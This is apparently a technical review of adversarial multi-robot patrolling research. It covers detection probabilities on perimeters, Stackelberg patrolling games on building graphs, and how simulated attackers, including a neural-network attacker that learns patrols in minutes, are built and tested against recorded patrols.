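Buermann and Zhang (2022), in *Multi-robot adversarial patrolling strategies via lattice paths*, found that on a closed perimeter, a robot that has to stop and turn is harder to evade than one that can move freely in either direction. Its best strategy detected the attacker with a probability up to 0.4 higher than the other robot's best strategy.

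They could compare the two types on a large scale because they had found a faster way to calculate the ppds. They drew a robot's possible movements as paths on a grid and used formulas from combinatorics to count the paths that reach a segment in time. This gives the same polynomials as the Markov chain but doesn't need the matrix. In their implementation, the matrix step took 44 hours on average for a circuit of 50 segments. Once they had the formulas, finding the best *p* took less than two and a half minutes on average for an omnidirectional robot on a circuit of 100 segments.

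For the longest attacks in the useful range, a robot with a heading caught the attacker more than 44% of the time on a circuit of 80 segments. An omnidirectional robot caught the attacker 23.5% of the time on a circuit of 10 segments and less than 10% of the time on a circuit of 28.

The explanation seems to be the movement rule rather than the robots' physical design. An omnidirectional robot in this model moves clockwise with probability *p* and anticlockwise otherwise. If *p* is near one half, it wanders near where it started, and if *p* is far from one half, it rarely goes back. A robot with a heading in effect remembers its last direction and usually keeps going that way, whichever way it is, so after a turn it covers ground in the new direction.

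An omnidirectional robot could presumably get the same benefit by remembering which way it last moved. Agmon and colleagues' 2011 results support this. When they kept the heading rule but let the robots turn instantly, every segment's ppd was at least as high as when turning took a step. Designers therefore have no reason to choose robots that turn slowly. In Buermann and Zhang's tests on 30 segments, longer turning times barely changed the detection probability, but each extra step of turning time lengthened the shortest attack the patrol could guard against by one step.

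### When the attacker knows nothing

The gain in the worst segment comes with a lower average. In the four-segment example, the average ppd falls from 75% to 34% as *p* goes from 1 to 1/2. Agmon, Sadov and colleagues considered an attacker who knows nothing about the patrol and picks a segment at random in *The Impact of Adversarial Knowledge on Adversarial Planning in Perimeter Patrol* (2008). Only the average matters against this attacker, and they proved that the best patrol of a closed perimeter is deterministic, with robots that never turn around.

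A robot can enter at most τ new segments in τ steps, and it reaches that maximum only by driving straight, because every turn takes time and sends it back over ground it has just covered. In the small example, the average ppd is (3*p* − *p*² + *p*³)/4, which increases with *p* up to *p* = 1.

With 12 segments between robots and an attack of 11 steps, a deterministic patrol catches the attacker in every segment but one, for an average detection rate of about 92%. The best patrol against a full-knowledge attacker raises the rate in the worst segment from 0% to 43% but lowers the average to 57.5%. In this case, a designer who wrongly assumes a well-informed attacker gives up about a third of the detections.

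Most attackers would know something, so the paper also proposes a compromise called Combine. It chooses *p* to keep the average ppd high and the differences between segments small, and a weight sets the balance between these two goals. To test the three approaches, Agmon and colleagues had 68 computer science students play the attacker in a game against four simulated robots. The students first saw only a still picture, then watched five seconds of each patrol, and finally had three minutes per patrol to attack as often as they liked and see the results.

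When the students had only the picture, they did worst against the deterministic patrol, as the theory predicts. They most often picked one of the two middle segments rather than choosing at random, perhaps because nothing else stood out. After the students had watched for five seconds, the three patrols had similar averages, but Combine's worst result was better than the deterministic patrol's. After longer practice, the patrol designed for full knowledge caught significantly more attacks than Combine.

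In some settings Combine's best *p* was 1, which made it deterministic. Its detection rate in those settings fell from 30% or more to about 20% when the first 30 seconds of play were excluded, so many students seem to have spotted the pattern in that time. They had a perfect view of a simple ring, and a patrol in a building would probably take longer to work out. Even so, a designer who relies on attackers not knowing the algorithm needs a good reason to think they won't watch the patrol first.

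### A second attack

In the models discussed so far, a robot that detects an intrusion reports it and drives on. In practice, it may have to stay to examine the place or confine the intruder, which leaves the other robots with more ground to cover. An attacker who expects this can plan a second attempt. Efrat Sless led a 2014 paper with Agmon and colleagues on how the remaining robots should regroup.

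In one example, seven robots patrol a perimeter of 84 segments, spaced 12 segments apart, and an attack takes eight steps. When one robot stops, its two neighbours are 24 segments apart. The remaining six need to spread out until they are 14 segments apart. The two neighbours have the furthest to go, at five segments each.

When a robot breaks down and an attacker may be watching, it is a mistake for the others to regroup as quickly as possible by driving straight to their new places. These movements are deterministic and leave stretches of the perimeter that no robot will reach in time, and a full-knowledge attacker can work out where those stretches are. Earlier researchers had aimed for the shortest possible regrouping, which makes sense if there is no attacker. The robot that stopped also has to keep watching the segments around it that its neighbours can't yet reach. In the example there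 are eight of these at first and none after four steps.

In 2019, Agmon and colleagues worked out what the team can guarantee during this period. If the defenders know exactly when the second attack will come, each robot can choose at random between a path forward and a path back. This gives every segment a ppd of at least 1/2, which is the best guarantee any plan can achieve. If they know only that the attack will fall within a certain window, the guaranteed ppd is lower, but still at least 1/4.

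Usually they would know neither, and then any fixed regrouping time is a weakness. All the robots have to be in their new places at a set moment, so just before and just after it they can't reach some of the segments between those places. In the example, a plan that allowed 15 steps for regrouping and prepared for an immediate second attack had a lowest ppd of 50%. When the second attack came 12 steps later, the plan's lowest ppd was zero.

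The solution is to make the regrouping time random too. The team first draws a time, and each robot then draws a path that takes exactly that long and ends at its new place. An optimisation program chooses the probabilities for both draws together to raise the lowest ppd. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with the time allowed. One test had 21,745 possible paths of 12 steps, but the program could ignore any path that another matched or beat in every segment at every moment, which left 3,355.

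Across ten settings with three to eight robots, the plans achieved 88–98% of the smaller team's guarantee once it has settled into its new positions. They chose the shortest regrouping time most often, so an occasional slower regrouping was enough to cover the gaps.

Good regrouping can't make up for the missing robot. In the 84-segment example, the guarantee is 15% with seven robots and 5% with six. With five, the robots would be almost 17 segments apart, so an eight-step attack would be below the useful range and the guarantee would be zero. A designer who expects robots to stop and deal with intruders needs a team large enough to lose one or two without the guarantee falling to zero.

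The analysis also rules out some attacks by assumption. The attackers fix the places and times of both attempts in advance, and the second goes ahead only if the first fails. Two attackers who struck at the same time could choose places so that the robots couldn't reach both. Agmon and colleagues leave this case out because, they argue, the attackers would not accept that one of them was certain to be caught. That assumption seems reasonable for burglars but weaker for attackers who can send a cheap drone as a decoy.

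### Guarantees inside a building

A perimeter is an unusually easy case because every section looks the same, so a single number can describe the whole patrol. In a building, each point has its own neighbours and some rooms matter more than others, so the patrol needs separate probabilities for each point.

In *Patrolling security games*, Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni (2012) model this as a game between one patrolling robot and one intruder on any graph. Some points on the graph are targets, each with its own value. The defender commits to a patrol strategy, and the attacker observes it and chooses the best response, which makes this a leader–follower, or Stackelberg, game. The attacker can also watch the defender's moves and wait indefinitely for a good moment to attack. Earlier security games, including one that Los Angeles International Airport used to place checkpoints, did not allow this.

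Basilico and colleagues first look for a deterministic route that returns to every target before an attack there could finish. Deciding whether such a route exists is NP-complete, but their algorithm usually found an answer within about ten seconds, even with hundreds of targets. If none exists, the robot has to randomise, and the calculation becomes much harder. They could find the best strategy for graphs of up to 75 points with 15 targets, and a good but not optimal one for up to 166 points with 30 targets.

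Those limits date from 2012, and faster computers and better solvers have probably raised them. But they apply to a single robot. The Cumberland map has 40 points, which is small for the patrol literature, and the Bristol attack tests treat every point on a map as a possible target.

#### How much memory a strategy needs

These sizes also rest on the assumption that the robot's next move depends only on its current position. Remembering earlier positions can help. Suppose a corridor has an office at each end and a junction in the middle, one step from each office, and an attack on an office takes four steps. A robot that remembers where it came from can alternate between the offices and return to each every four steps, so it always arrives in time. A robot without memory must choose a direction at random at the junction. If an attack starts just after it leaves an office, it returns after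 two steps with probability 1/2 and after four steps with probability 1/4, so it misses a quarter of such attacks.

Basilico and colleagues (2012) report that memory makes little difference. Their optimal strategies without memory achieved at least 99% of the quality of the best strategies with more memory, and their sub-optimal ones achieved at least 86%. The effect on security depends on how quality is scored. *Asynchronous Multi-Robot Patrolling Against Intrusions in Arbitrary Topologies* (Basilico, Gatti and Villa, 2010) scores a patrol by the total value of the targets that remain safe. With 15 equally valuable targets and one attack, a patrol that never caught anyone would still keep 14 targets safe and score 93% of the maximum. If the 2012 percentages use the same scoring, a score of 99% could go with a much larger loss in the probability of detection.

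On a perimeter, memory does not always help. In the four-segment example, the robots catch an attacker directly behind them only if they turn immediately and then drive forward. If they turn with probability *a* now and, having turned, would turn again with probability *b* on the next step, the ppd of that segment is *a*(1 − *b*). Keeping it above 1/4 would require *b* to be smaller than *a*, the next probability to be smaller than *b*, and so on. After enough turns in a row, no valid probability would be left. As long as the robots move together and can only go straight or turn, no amount of memory improves on 1/4.

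Adding memory also requires more computation. A robot that can go on, turn or wait has three choices at each step, so each extra step of memory multiplies the number of histories by three. With five steps of memory on 84 segments, a designer would have to set probabilities for about 20,000 histories. Agmon and colleagues point to a different approach by Kučera and Lamser (2016), who start with a simple strategy and improve it in rounds, adding memory without working through every history of a given length. This approach also handles only a single patroller.

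#### Several robots, and a map that changes

The calculation grows even faster with the number of robots. If each robot's move depends on where all the others are, the strategy needs probabilities for every combination of positions. Four robots on Cumberland's 40 points have 2.56 million combinations, and twelve robots have about 1.7 × 10<sup>19</sup>. Basilico and colleagues therefore also consider robots that each follow their own probabilities, whatever the others do. For four robots on 40 points, this needs at most 6,400 probabilities. But the robots can't respond to one another, so two of them may cover the same corridor while another corridor stays empty.

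Their 2010 paper also covers how many robots a site needs before it can guarantee anything. They call a target exposed if no robot is close enough to reach it before an attack would finish. A full-knowledge attacker who waits for a target to become exposed is certain to succeed. The method finds groups of targets that one robot can patrol without ever exposing any of them, then finds the smallest number of groups that covers the whole site. That number is the minimum team size for robots that act independently, though coordinated robots can sometimes manage with fewer.

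Robots patrolling a ring-shaped perimeter should always move in step, but Basilico and colleagues point out that forcing them to do so on other graphs can make the patrol worse. In a building, for example, a robot in a dead end has to turn back, while one on a loop may do better to keep going.

Like a central planner's routes, these strategies depend on a fixed map. If a corridor is blocked, a robot may arrive too late at targets that were protected under the original calculation, and the guarantee does not hold again until the designer re-solves the game.

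## Which simulated attackers are used to test patrols, and what does each assume?

The guarantees worked out for perimeter patrols don't extend to decentralised strategies such as DTAP and CBLS, so researchers test these strategies with simulated attackers and count how many attacks succeed. The number depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Agmon, Kraus and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Uncertainty in Multi-Robot Patrol* that a realistic attacker has some knowledge but not full knowledge. Most attackers in the literature also have partial knowledge.

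| Attacker | What it knows | Where it strikes | When it strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | A random point | A random moment |
| Deterministic | When a robot leaves a point | The point the robot has just left | Immediately |
| Statistical | The past gaps between visits to one point | That point | When it forecasts a long enough gap |
| Intelligent, with an assigned target | The patrol's probabilities and the robot's position | A point it has no say in | When the robot is badly placed to get there |
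| Intelligent, with a free choice | The same | The point with the highest expected gain | The same |
| Full-knowledge | The patrol algorithm and every robot's position | The weakest point | The best available moment |
| Probabilistic | Every robot's position, every point's idleness and a log of past patrolling | Any point | In a situation that its model rates as favourable |

### Random and deterministic attackers

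The random attacker tests only coverage. Its chance of success depends on how long the gaps between visits are, so it misses any pattern in their order. It also makes no use of extra time, and in the 2025 experiments by Ward and colleagues it succeeded 53% of the time with a time horizon of five minutes and 52% with an hour.

The deterministic attacker strikes the first point that it sees a robot leave. *Stochastic Patrolling in Adversarial Settings* (Asghar and Smith, 2016) notes that no other timing is better against a single robot on a fixed tour that takes longer than the attack. Against decentralised teams, the attacker did worse than guessing, succeeding in 37% of scenarios overall and only 25% against CBLS and RAND. Ward and colleagues explain that it did badly against strategies whose robots often turn straight back to the point they have just left.

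DTAP's robots don't do that, and the deterministic attacker succeeded against them 57% of the time, compared with 42% for the random attacker. Of the four strategies in those experiments, DTAP was the best against the random attacker and the worst against the deterministic one. A designer who used only one of these attackers would get a misleading ranking.

The deterministic attacker would probably be more dangerous if it waited for a certain time after the patroller left before attacking, and restarted the count if the patroller came back. In *The Uniformed Patroller Game* (2019), this is the best strategy for an attacker who can see only whether the patroller is at the chosen point.

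Suppose a robot wanders along a long corridor, moving one point left or right at random at each step, and an attack takes three steps. If the attack starts as the robot leaves, it succeeds 50% of the time, because the robot comes straight back in the other half of cases. If the attacker waits until two steps have passed without a return, the robot must be two points away, and the chance of success is 75%. After four steps without a return it is 83%, because the longer the robot stays away, the further off it is likely to be. On a fixed tour, waiting instead brings the next visit closer.

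### Forecasting the next visit

Sak, Wainer and Goldenstein (2008), in *Probabilistic Multiagent Patrolling*, tested patrols against a random attacker, a waiting attacker that strikes when a robot leaves, and a statistical attacker. The statistical attacker watches one point and records the gaps between visits. When a gap ends, it looks for the most similar gap in its records and takes the one that followed, *y*, as its forecast. It then multiplies the forecast by ρ, the correlation between consecutive gaps, and attacks if

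*y* × ρ > τ

For instance, if the forecast is 80 seconds and ρ is 0.5, the attacker counts on 40 seconds, so it would launch a 30-second attack but not a 45-second one.

The rule exposes some patrols with repeating patterns but misses others. On the ring where gaps of 30 and 90 seconds alternate, every short gap follows a long one, so ρ is −1 and the product is always negative. The attacker therefore never strikes, however obvious the pattern. If all the gaps are equal, the correlation is undefined and the rule can't be applied. Sak and colleagues also averaged only over runs with at least one attempted attack, so a patrol that the attacker never strikes is left out of the average.

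The test covered 500 random graphs with teams of two, four and six robots. The attack durations were fractions and multiples of *L*/*n*, the length of the shortest tour divided by the number of robots, which is the gap that an evenly spaced team would leave. With four robots, the highest-ranked strategies against each attacker stopped these shares of attacks:

| Attacker | Best strategy | Attack lasting half of *L*/*n* | Attack lasting *L*/*n* |
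|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A separate region and fixed tour for each robot | 47% | 87% |
| Waiting | One fixed tour that all robots share | 32% | 57% |
| Statistical | Shared tours, with each robot picking a near-shortest tour at random each lap | 29% | 51% |

This study's published tables show that the best method depends on the attacker, though the differences were not always large. For example, picking among near-shortest tours stopped 56% of the waiting attacker's longer attempts, almost as many as the fixed tour. Agmon and colleagues later summarised the study as finding that no method was best everywhere and that the best choice depended on the structure of the graph. The tables don't show that, because they average over all 500 graphs.

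Random walks left long gaps between visits, so they did badly against all three attackers. Sak and colleagues still took the results against the statistical attacker as evidence that a patrol needs some unpredictability.

One of their conclusions looks doubtful. They found regions more effective than shared tours against random attackers, even when the robots on a shared tour were supposed to start roughly equally spaced. Four equally spaced robots on a shared tour should stop 50% of random attacks lasting half of *L*/*n* and all of those lasting *L*/*n*, but the reported figures are 41% and 69%. Robots placed at random along the tour would stop 41% and 68%, so the spacing seems to have been random in practice. Equally spaced robots would have outperformed regions at both durations.

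The graphs also have far more edges than a typical floor plan would. Sak and colleagues joined every pair of points and then removed at most about 5% of the edges, so a graph of 90 points has at least 3,800 edges. Cumberland has 44 edges for its 40 points. A graph with thousands of edges has many near-shortest tours, but a building with only a few loops may have very few, so the strategy that did best against the statistical attacker might be hard to reproduce indoors.

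### Attackers that know the odds

Asghar and Smith model one robot that chooses its next point with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current point. Each of their four attackers gains φ<sub>*j*</sub>, the importance of point *j*, if it attacks *j* and the robot doesn't visit that point during the attack. The first two are versions of the random and deterministic attackers that strike important points more often. The other two have watched the robot long enough to know its probabilities exactly.

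From those probabilities, an attacker can calculate *s<sub>ij</sub>*, the chance that an attack on point *j* succeeds if it starts when the robot is at point *i*. The third attacker has a target that it can't change, which it receives with a probability proportional to the target's importance. It then waits until the robot is at whichever point makes *s<sub>ij</sub>* highest. If the importances add up to 1, its expected gain is

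Σ<sub>*j*</sub> φ<sub>*j*</sub>² max<sub>*i*</sub> *s<sub>ij</sub>*

The importance appears twice because it determines both how often the point is a target and how much the attacker gains there.

The best defence against this attacker is a deterministic closed route that the robot can finish within τ. The points on the route are chosen to maximise the sum of their squared importances, which is known as the orienteering problem. Every point on the route is then completely safe, and every other point is completely exposed. Adding another point would make the route too long, and the attacker could find an opening at points that had been safe.

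Asghar and Smith's example is an indoor grid of 52 equally important points and an attack that lasts 44 steps. A 44-step route covers 41 points, so the attacker succeeds only if its target is one of the other 11, which happens 21% of the time. The best random patrol their search found let the attacker succeed 28% of the time. The search can stop at a local optimum, but they proved that no patrol can do better than the route.

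The proof depends on the attacker not choosing its target. The fourth attacker chooses both the place and the time, so against the same patrol it would pick one of the 11 exposed points and succeed every time. The third attacker is a fair model of a thief ordered to enter one particular room, if the designer doesn't know which, but few designers would accept a patrol that never visits a fifth of the building on the basis of that model.

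Tests with the fourth attacker also show that designing only for speed can make a patrol more vulnerable. Asghar and Smith compared a random patrol designed to minimise the average time to reach a point with one designed against this attacker. The patrol designed against the attacker did better on all 40 small graphs. In the five cases they report in detail, the attacker's expected gain was 21% to 56% higher against the patrol designed for speed.

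### Full knowledge and foresight

In the theory of perimeter patrols, a full-knowledge attacker knows the probability of each random turn but not which turns the robots will take. Ward and colleagues use the same name for an attacker that foresees the robots' moves, which they include as a theoretical baseline. In their tests, it strikes the first point where an attack is certain to work, even against RAND, whose choices no real attacker could know in advance.

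An attacker with foresight needs only one opening anywhere in the building, so its success rate is the share of recordings in which some point goes unvisited for τ. That rate was 86% against DTAP and 99% or more against the other three strategies, so only DTAP had an appreciable share of recordings without any opening. But when an attack took 30 seconds, the attacker beat practically every patrol, so results at that duration can't help a designer choose between them. Tests with this attacker also can't show any benefit from unpredictability, because it knows every random choice before the robot makes it.

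### Learning from a log

A more plausible attacker would have to work out from watching which situations are favourable. Ward and Hunt built one in 2023, which later papers call the probabilistic attacker. Ward and colleagues used it again in 2024 to test their own patrol strategies. It works in five steps:

1. Simulate the patrol and log the robots' movements and the idleness of every point.
2. Learn to estimate the chance that an attack on a point will succeed from the point's idleness and the robots' distances and velocities. The log contains the answers, since it shows whether a robot arrived during the next τ seconds.
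3. Learn how often each of these situations, or states, occurs.
4. Select a set of "attack states" in which the attacker will strike, so as to maximise the chance of a successful attack within the time horizon.
5. Run the attacker on logs that it has not seen before and record how often it succeeds.

The third step is needed because the most favourable state may never occur. Suppose one state gives a 90% chance of success but occurs on average once an hour, and another gives 70% and occurs three times an hour. If both occur independently at random, an attacker with one hour who waits for the better state has a 63% chance of seeing it, for an overall success rate of 57%. If it attacks in whichever state occurs first, it almost always gets a chance to attack, and its success rate is 74%. With six hours, waiting is better, with a success rate of 90% compared with 75% for attacking in the first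 state that occurs.

The fifth step prevents coincidences from counting as successes for the attacker. In any log, some point will have gone unvisited for a long time after an unusual arrangement of the robots, and an attacker tested on the same log would seem to have found a weakness.

Ward and colleagues recommend six hours of log for stable estimates, but that provides little data on rare states. A state that occurs once an hour appears about six times, and even if an attack would have worked all six times, the true success rate could be as low as 61%. The model does better if it can learn from similar states.

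According to Ward and Hunt, the method reveals things about a patrol's performance that the usual analysis would miss. In the 2024 tests, for example, SEBS had lower relative mean idleness than DTAP (1.19 compared with 1.26), but DTAP did very slightly better against the attacker. The two scores, 0.378 and 0.375, were close enough to call a tie. SEBS's 6% advantage in idleness brought no advantage in security, which a designer could not have learned from idleness alone.

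The drawback of the probabilistic attacker is that it has to watch the patrol for a long time. Ward and colleagues report that with six hours to learn, it clearly beat the random and deterministic attackers. In 2025, they adapted it to work within a short time horizon, and it succeeded 47% of the time with five minutes, 51% with twenty minutes and 56% with an hour. The random attacker succeeded 52% or 53% of the time at each horizon, and they did not consider the difference significant. They therefore designed the TCML attacker to learn from much less data.

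### What the attackers take for granted

These attackers differ in what they know but share several assumptions. Some make the test stricter than reality and others make it laxer.

Assuming **constant visibility** mostly makes the test stricter, because a real attacker inside a building might see only one corridor. Theoretical work makes similarly strong assumptions. *Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (2025) still assumes an attacker who knows the defender's strategy and observes the defender's location. Asghar's thesis, *Multi-Robot Path Planning for Persistent Monitoring in Stochastic and Adversarial Environments*, relaxes this by limiting how long the attacker can watch, but only for a single robot.

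An attacker with a poor view can still be a threat. In *The Uniformed Patroller Game*, the attacker sees only one point, yet on several networks it has an optimal strategy that requires no knowledge of how the patroller moves. The statistical attacker also needs to watch only one point, so someone with a desk near the server room could collect the same data.

A real insider might also know things that the simulated attackers don't, such as the charging schedule, and so know when the team will be short of robots. Ward and colleagues leave energy out of their simulations, which makes their test less demanding in this respect. *Energy as a Concealable State in Adversarial UAV Patrolling* (2026) models a patrolling drone whose battery level is hidden, so the attacker has to infer it from the drone's behaviour, though the work on deception and inference is unfinished.

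Assuming **unnoticed entry** makes the test stricter, because an outsider would have to pass other points on the way in and out and could meet a robot on either trip. This doesn't apply to the trusted insider whom Ward and colleagues have in mind. Asghar and Smith's attackers also appear at the target, stay for the length of the attack and never travel through the building.

Assuming **a single, uninterrupted attempt** makes the test easier for a patrol to pass. It seems odd for an attacker who can see every robot to stay put as one approaches, when a real one might leave and come back later. Sak and colleagues give the example of a safe with a combination lock that a guard checks every 50 minutes. A thief who hides just before each visit can keep trying combinations for as long as it takes, because a half-finished search leaves no trace. A thief who needs 60 minutes to cut the safe open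 will fail, because the guard will see the damage. The rule that a patrol is safe if no gap exceeds τ therefore applies only to attacks that the attacker can't pause.

Assuming **certain detection** also makes a test less strict. Sak and colleagues assume that a robot checks a point instantly, and Ward and colleagues assume that any visit stops the attack. In *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment* (2026), a patroller searching the right place discovers the attacker at a given rate, so a short visit can fail. If discovery takes ten seconds of searching on average and the robot stays for five, it has only a 39% chance of finding the attacker. More frequent visits therefore help less if the robot has to shorten each visit to make them.

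In the same paper, an attack does harm for as long as it continues, so the patroller tries to find it quickly. This may better describe the eavesdropping device that Ward and colleagues use as their example. A robot that found the device an hour later would still prevent most of the damage, but their tests would count the attack as a success.

**Treating all points as equal** can bias the result in either direction. An attacker who will settle for any of Cumberland's 40 points can take whichever offers an opening first, while one who wants the server room has to wait for an opening there, so the success rate is higher than it would be for most individual rooms. But a modest success rate over the whole building could also hide a very high one at the server room. Simulating attacks on each important point separately would show the difference, using the same recordings.

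## How does a simulated attacker learn a patrol it has never seen?

In September 2025, Ward and colleagues presented the time-constrained machine learning (TCML) attacker, which needs to observe a patrol for much less time than Ward and Hunt's earlier probabilistic attacker. It has the map and can observe every robot, but it has no information about the patrol strategy and must learn and attack within a fixed time. It is built around a small neural network, a program that turns measurements into forecasts and adjusts its internal weights to reduce its errors. The weights start out random in every scenario, so the attacker carries nothing over from one building or strategy to the next.

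### What the attacker measures

At every timestep (one second in the group's 2024 logs), the attacker calculates three numbers for each point on the patrol graph. One is the point's idleness. The other two describe where the robots are and which way they are going. If robot *r* is *x<sub>r</sub>* metres from the point by the shortest route and is approaching it at *u<sub>r</sub>* metres per second, they are

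distance metric = Σ<sub>*r*</sub> 1 / *x<sub>r</sub>*

velocity metric = Σ<sub>*r*</sub> *u<sub>r</sub>* / *x<sub>r</sub>*

The distance metric is high when robots are close. In the velocity metric, a robot moving away has a negative speed. For a single approaching robot, the velocity metric is one divided by the number of seconds until it arrives, if its speed stays constant.

Suppose two robots are 10 and 40 metres from a door, both driving at 0.5 metres per second. The distance metric is 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.125. If the near robot is leaving and the far one is approaching, the velocity metric is −0.05 + 0.0125 = −0.0375. If both turn round, the velocity metric becomes +0.0375. The distances are the same in both cases, but the first case is much better for an attacker.

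Summing over the robots gives three numbers per point for any team size, so the same design works against one robot or twelve. But the sums lose information. Two robots each 20 metres away produce the same distance metric as one robot 10 metres away. The attacker also can't tell the robots apart, so it can't learn that one always turns left at a junction while another always turns right.

### From measurements to forecasts

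The network receives these three numbers for every point over the last *t*<sub>obs</sub> timesteps, a window whose length Ward and colleagues do not state. It processes them in three stages:

1. A small network called *D*<sub>0</sub> takes the three numbers for one point at one timestep, passes them through six hidden units and produces a single number.
2. A layer called *D*<sub>1</sub> combines a point's numbers from the whole window into one score. It can give recent moments more weight than earlier ones, or respond to a trend.
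3. A final layer, *D*<sub>2</sub>, takes the scores of all *n* points and produces *n* forecasts between 0 and 1, one for each point. A high forecast means that an attack launched there now would probably succeed.

Each layer calculates weighted sums of its inputs. The first two layers then leave positive results alone and multiply negative ones by 0.3, which lets the network represent relationships that aren't straight lines. The last layer uses a sigmoid function to convert its results to values between 0 and 1.

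The network uses the same *D*<sub>0</sub> and *D*<sub>1</sub> for every point, so what it learns from one point also changes its forecasts for the others. *D*<sub>0</sub> has only 24 weights, not counting constants. *D*<sub>2</sub> is where the network can learn about a particular building, because it has a weight for every pair of points, or 1,600 on the 40-point Cumberland map. For instance, if robots usually go from one office to the next, the first office's score can help forecast a visit to the second.

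With 1,600 weights and little data, the last layer could easily fit coincidences in the data. Ward and colleagues therefore add a penalty, known as L1 regularisation, that pushes weights towards zero unless they improve the forecasts. The penalty is 0.1 times the average absolute value of the layer's weights. They chose regularisation they describe as more aggressive than might typically be desirable because they wanted the attacker to learn quickly from a few minutes of data.

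### Answers that arrive τ seconds later

To learn, the network has to compare its forecasts with what happened. The attacker can do this without attacking anything, because it only needs to wait and see whether a robot comes. Once τ seconds have passed since an observation, the attacker labels each point according to whether an attack launched at that moment would have succeeded. The point's idleness is enough to work this out:

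label for point *v* at time *t* = 1 if *I<sub>v</sub>*(*t* + τ) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

If the idleness is at least τ, no robot has visited since the observation. If it is lower, a robot has visited and would have caught the attacker.

At every timestep after that, the attacker draws four windows of observations from the labelled part of its log and adjusts the weights to bring the forecasts closer to the labels. It uses Adam, a standard training method, with a learning rate of 0.001. Old observations stay in the log, so the network can train on the same one more than once.

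Each second of watching produces a label for every point, but the labels are far from independent. After ten minutes on Cumberland, with τ at 90 seconds, the attacker has about 510 labelled seconds and 20,400 labels. In the 2024 tests by Ward and colleagues, twelve robots using DTAP had a mean idleness of 27.9 seconds on this map, so the average gap between visits was at most about 56 seconds. At that rate, the robots would make roughly 370 visits in 510 seconds. The labels change only because of these visits, and a single robot moving along a corridor makes several of them.

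### When to stop watching

An attacker with one attempt can strike too early, while its forecasts are still poor, or wait so long that no opening appears in the time left. Ward and colleagues handle this with a rule for when the attacker becomes "armed", and it can't attack before then.

The attacker records the network's outputs and uses them to estimate how often an opening occurs, meaning a timestep in which the network forecasts success at one or more points. It uses this rate and the time remaining to estimate the chance that the network will still launch an attack early enough to finish. The attacker arms once at least half of *T* has passed and this chance has fallen below 0.999. Until then, it can keep learning with almost no estimated risk of missing the opportunity to attack.

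The paper gives no formula for the estimate, although the code is public. The simplest version would treat every second as independent. If the network sees an opening in a share *q* of seconds, and *R* seconds remain in which an attack could start, then

chance of launching in time = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*R*</sup>

With *T* = 1,200 seconds and τ = 90 seconds, an attack has to start by 1,110 seconds. Under this formula, the time of arming would depend on *q* as follows:

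| Share of seconds in which the network sees an opening | Time of arming |
|---|---|
| 1% | 600 s |
| 2% | about 770 s |
| 5% | about 975 s |
| 50% | about 1,100 s |

The more often the network detects openings, the longer the attacker can keep learning before it arms. Against a single robot in a large building, some point is almost always safe to attack, so the attacker would arm just before the last moment an attack could start. It could then choose where to attack but would have hardly any choice of when.

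#### A twenty-minute scenario

Suppose the attacker faces a large team on Cumberland with the same *T* and τ, and the network settles at seeing an opening in 2% of seconds. The scenario might go like this:

- **0 seconds.** The network's weights are random. The attacker starts logging.
- **90 seconds.** The first labels arrive, for the observation at 0 seconds. From about this point, as soon as it has a full window of labelled observations, the network trains once per second.
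- **600 seconds.** Half of *T* has passed. An attack could start at any time in the next 510 seconds, and the estimated chance of launching one is above 99.99%, so the attacker keeps learning.
- **770 seconds.** About 340 seconds remain for starting an attack. The estimate drops below 99.9% and the attacker arms.
- **815 seconds.** The network forecasts success at a storeroom, and the attacker strikes.
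- **905 seconds.** If no robot has visited the storeroom since 815 seconds, the attack succeeds. If a robot has come, it fails. The attacker doesn't get another attempt either way.

If the network had detected no opening between 770 and 1,110 seconds, the attacker would never have attacked, and the scenario would have counted as a failure.

One possible weakness of the rule is that it treats seconds as independent, although an opening that exists now will usually still exist a second later. If openings last 20 seconds on average and the attacker sees one in 2% of seconds, a new one appears only about every 1,000 seconds. The chance of meeting one in the last 340 seconds is then about 31%, so an attacker that relied on the simple formula would often run out of time.

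The other weakness is that the rule depends on how often the network forecasts success, not on how often its forecasts are correct. A badly trained network that forecasts success too often would delay arming, which at least gives it more time to train. Once armed, though, the attacker would strike on the first forecast of success, even if most of the recent forecasts had been wrong. Since every forecast gets a label τ seconds later, a natural improvement would be to compare recent forecasts with their labels before striking.

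### A trial on 3,000 recorded patrols

Ward and colleagues compared the TCML attacker with the random, deterministic, probabilistic and full-knowledge attackers on their 3,000 one-hour recordings. The recordings cover four strategies (DTAP, CBLS, ER and RAND), three maps ("Example", "Cumberland" and "DIAG floor 1") and teams of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 robots, with 50 recordings of each combination.

Every attacker then ran against each recording under every combination of three time horizons (300, 1,200 and 3,600 seconds) and three attack durations (30, 90 and 180 seconds). This gave 27,000 scenarios per attacker, and the TCML attacker trained a new network in each one. The network's small size helps make this much training practical.

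The three strategies other than RAND already had strong reputations for keeping idleness low. Testing a new attacker only on poor patrols would have shown little, because almost any attacker can beat them. The three strategies also work in quite different ways, so an attacker that did well only against auctions would have shown a weakness against ER or CBLS.

The recordings came from ROS Patrolling Sim, which runs on a general robot simulator called Stage. According to ROS Index, Stage uses simple models of many devices, which need little computation and don't closely imitate any of them. Its developers wanted it to be just realistic enough for users to move control programs between simulated and real robots. For an attacker that only needs positions and visit times, the exact behaviour of a laser sensor probably matters less than the delays it causes. Ward and colleagues also ran the attackers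 on a smaller set of recordings from physical robots and saw the same general trends.

### What extra time buys

Averaged over strategies, maps, team sizes and attack durations, the attackers succeeded this often:

| Attacker | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Random | 53% | 53% | 52% |
| Probabilistic | 47% | 51% | 56% |
| TCML | 60% | 71% | 76% |
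| Full-knowledge | 94% | 96% | 97% |

The TCML attacker beat the other three realistic attackers at every horizon. Its lead over the random attacker grew from 7 percentage points with five minutes to 24 with an hour. Most of the improvement came early, with 11 points between five and twenty minutes and 5 in the following forty.

The random and deterministic attackers don't learn, so their flat results are evidence that the patrols themselves did not become easier to attack over the hour. More time can help the TCML attacker because the network has more to learn from and because the attacker can wait longer for an opening. The trial doesn't separate these two effects. A designer could test them separately by letting the attacker train for an hour on one recording and then giving it only a few minutes to strike in another. The result would help the designer decide whether to keep strangers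 from watching the robots or just limit how long they can stay.

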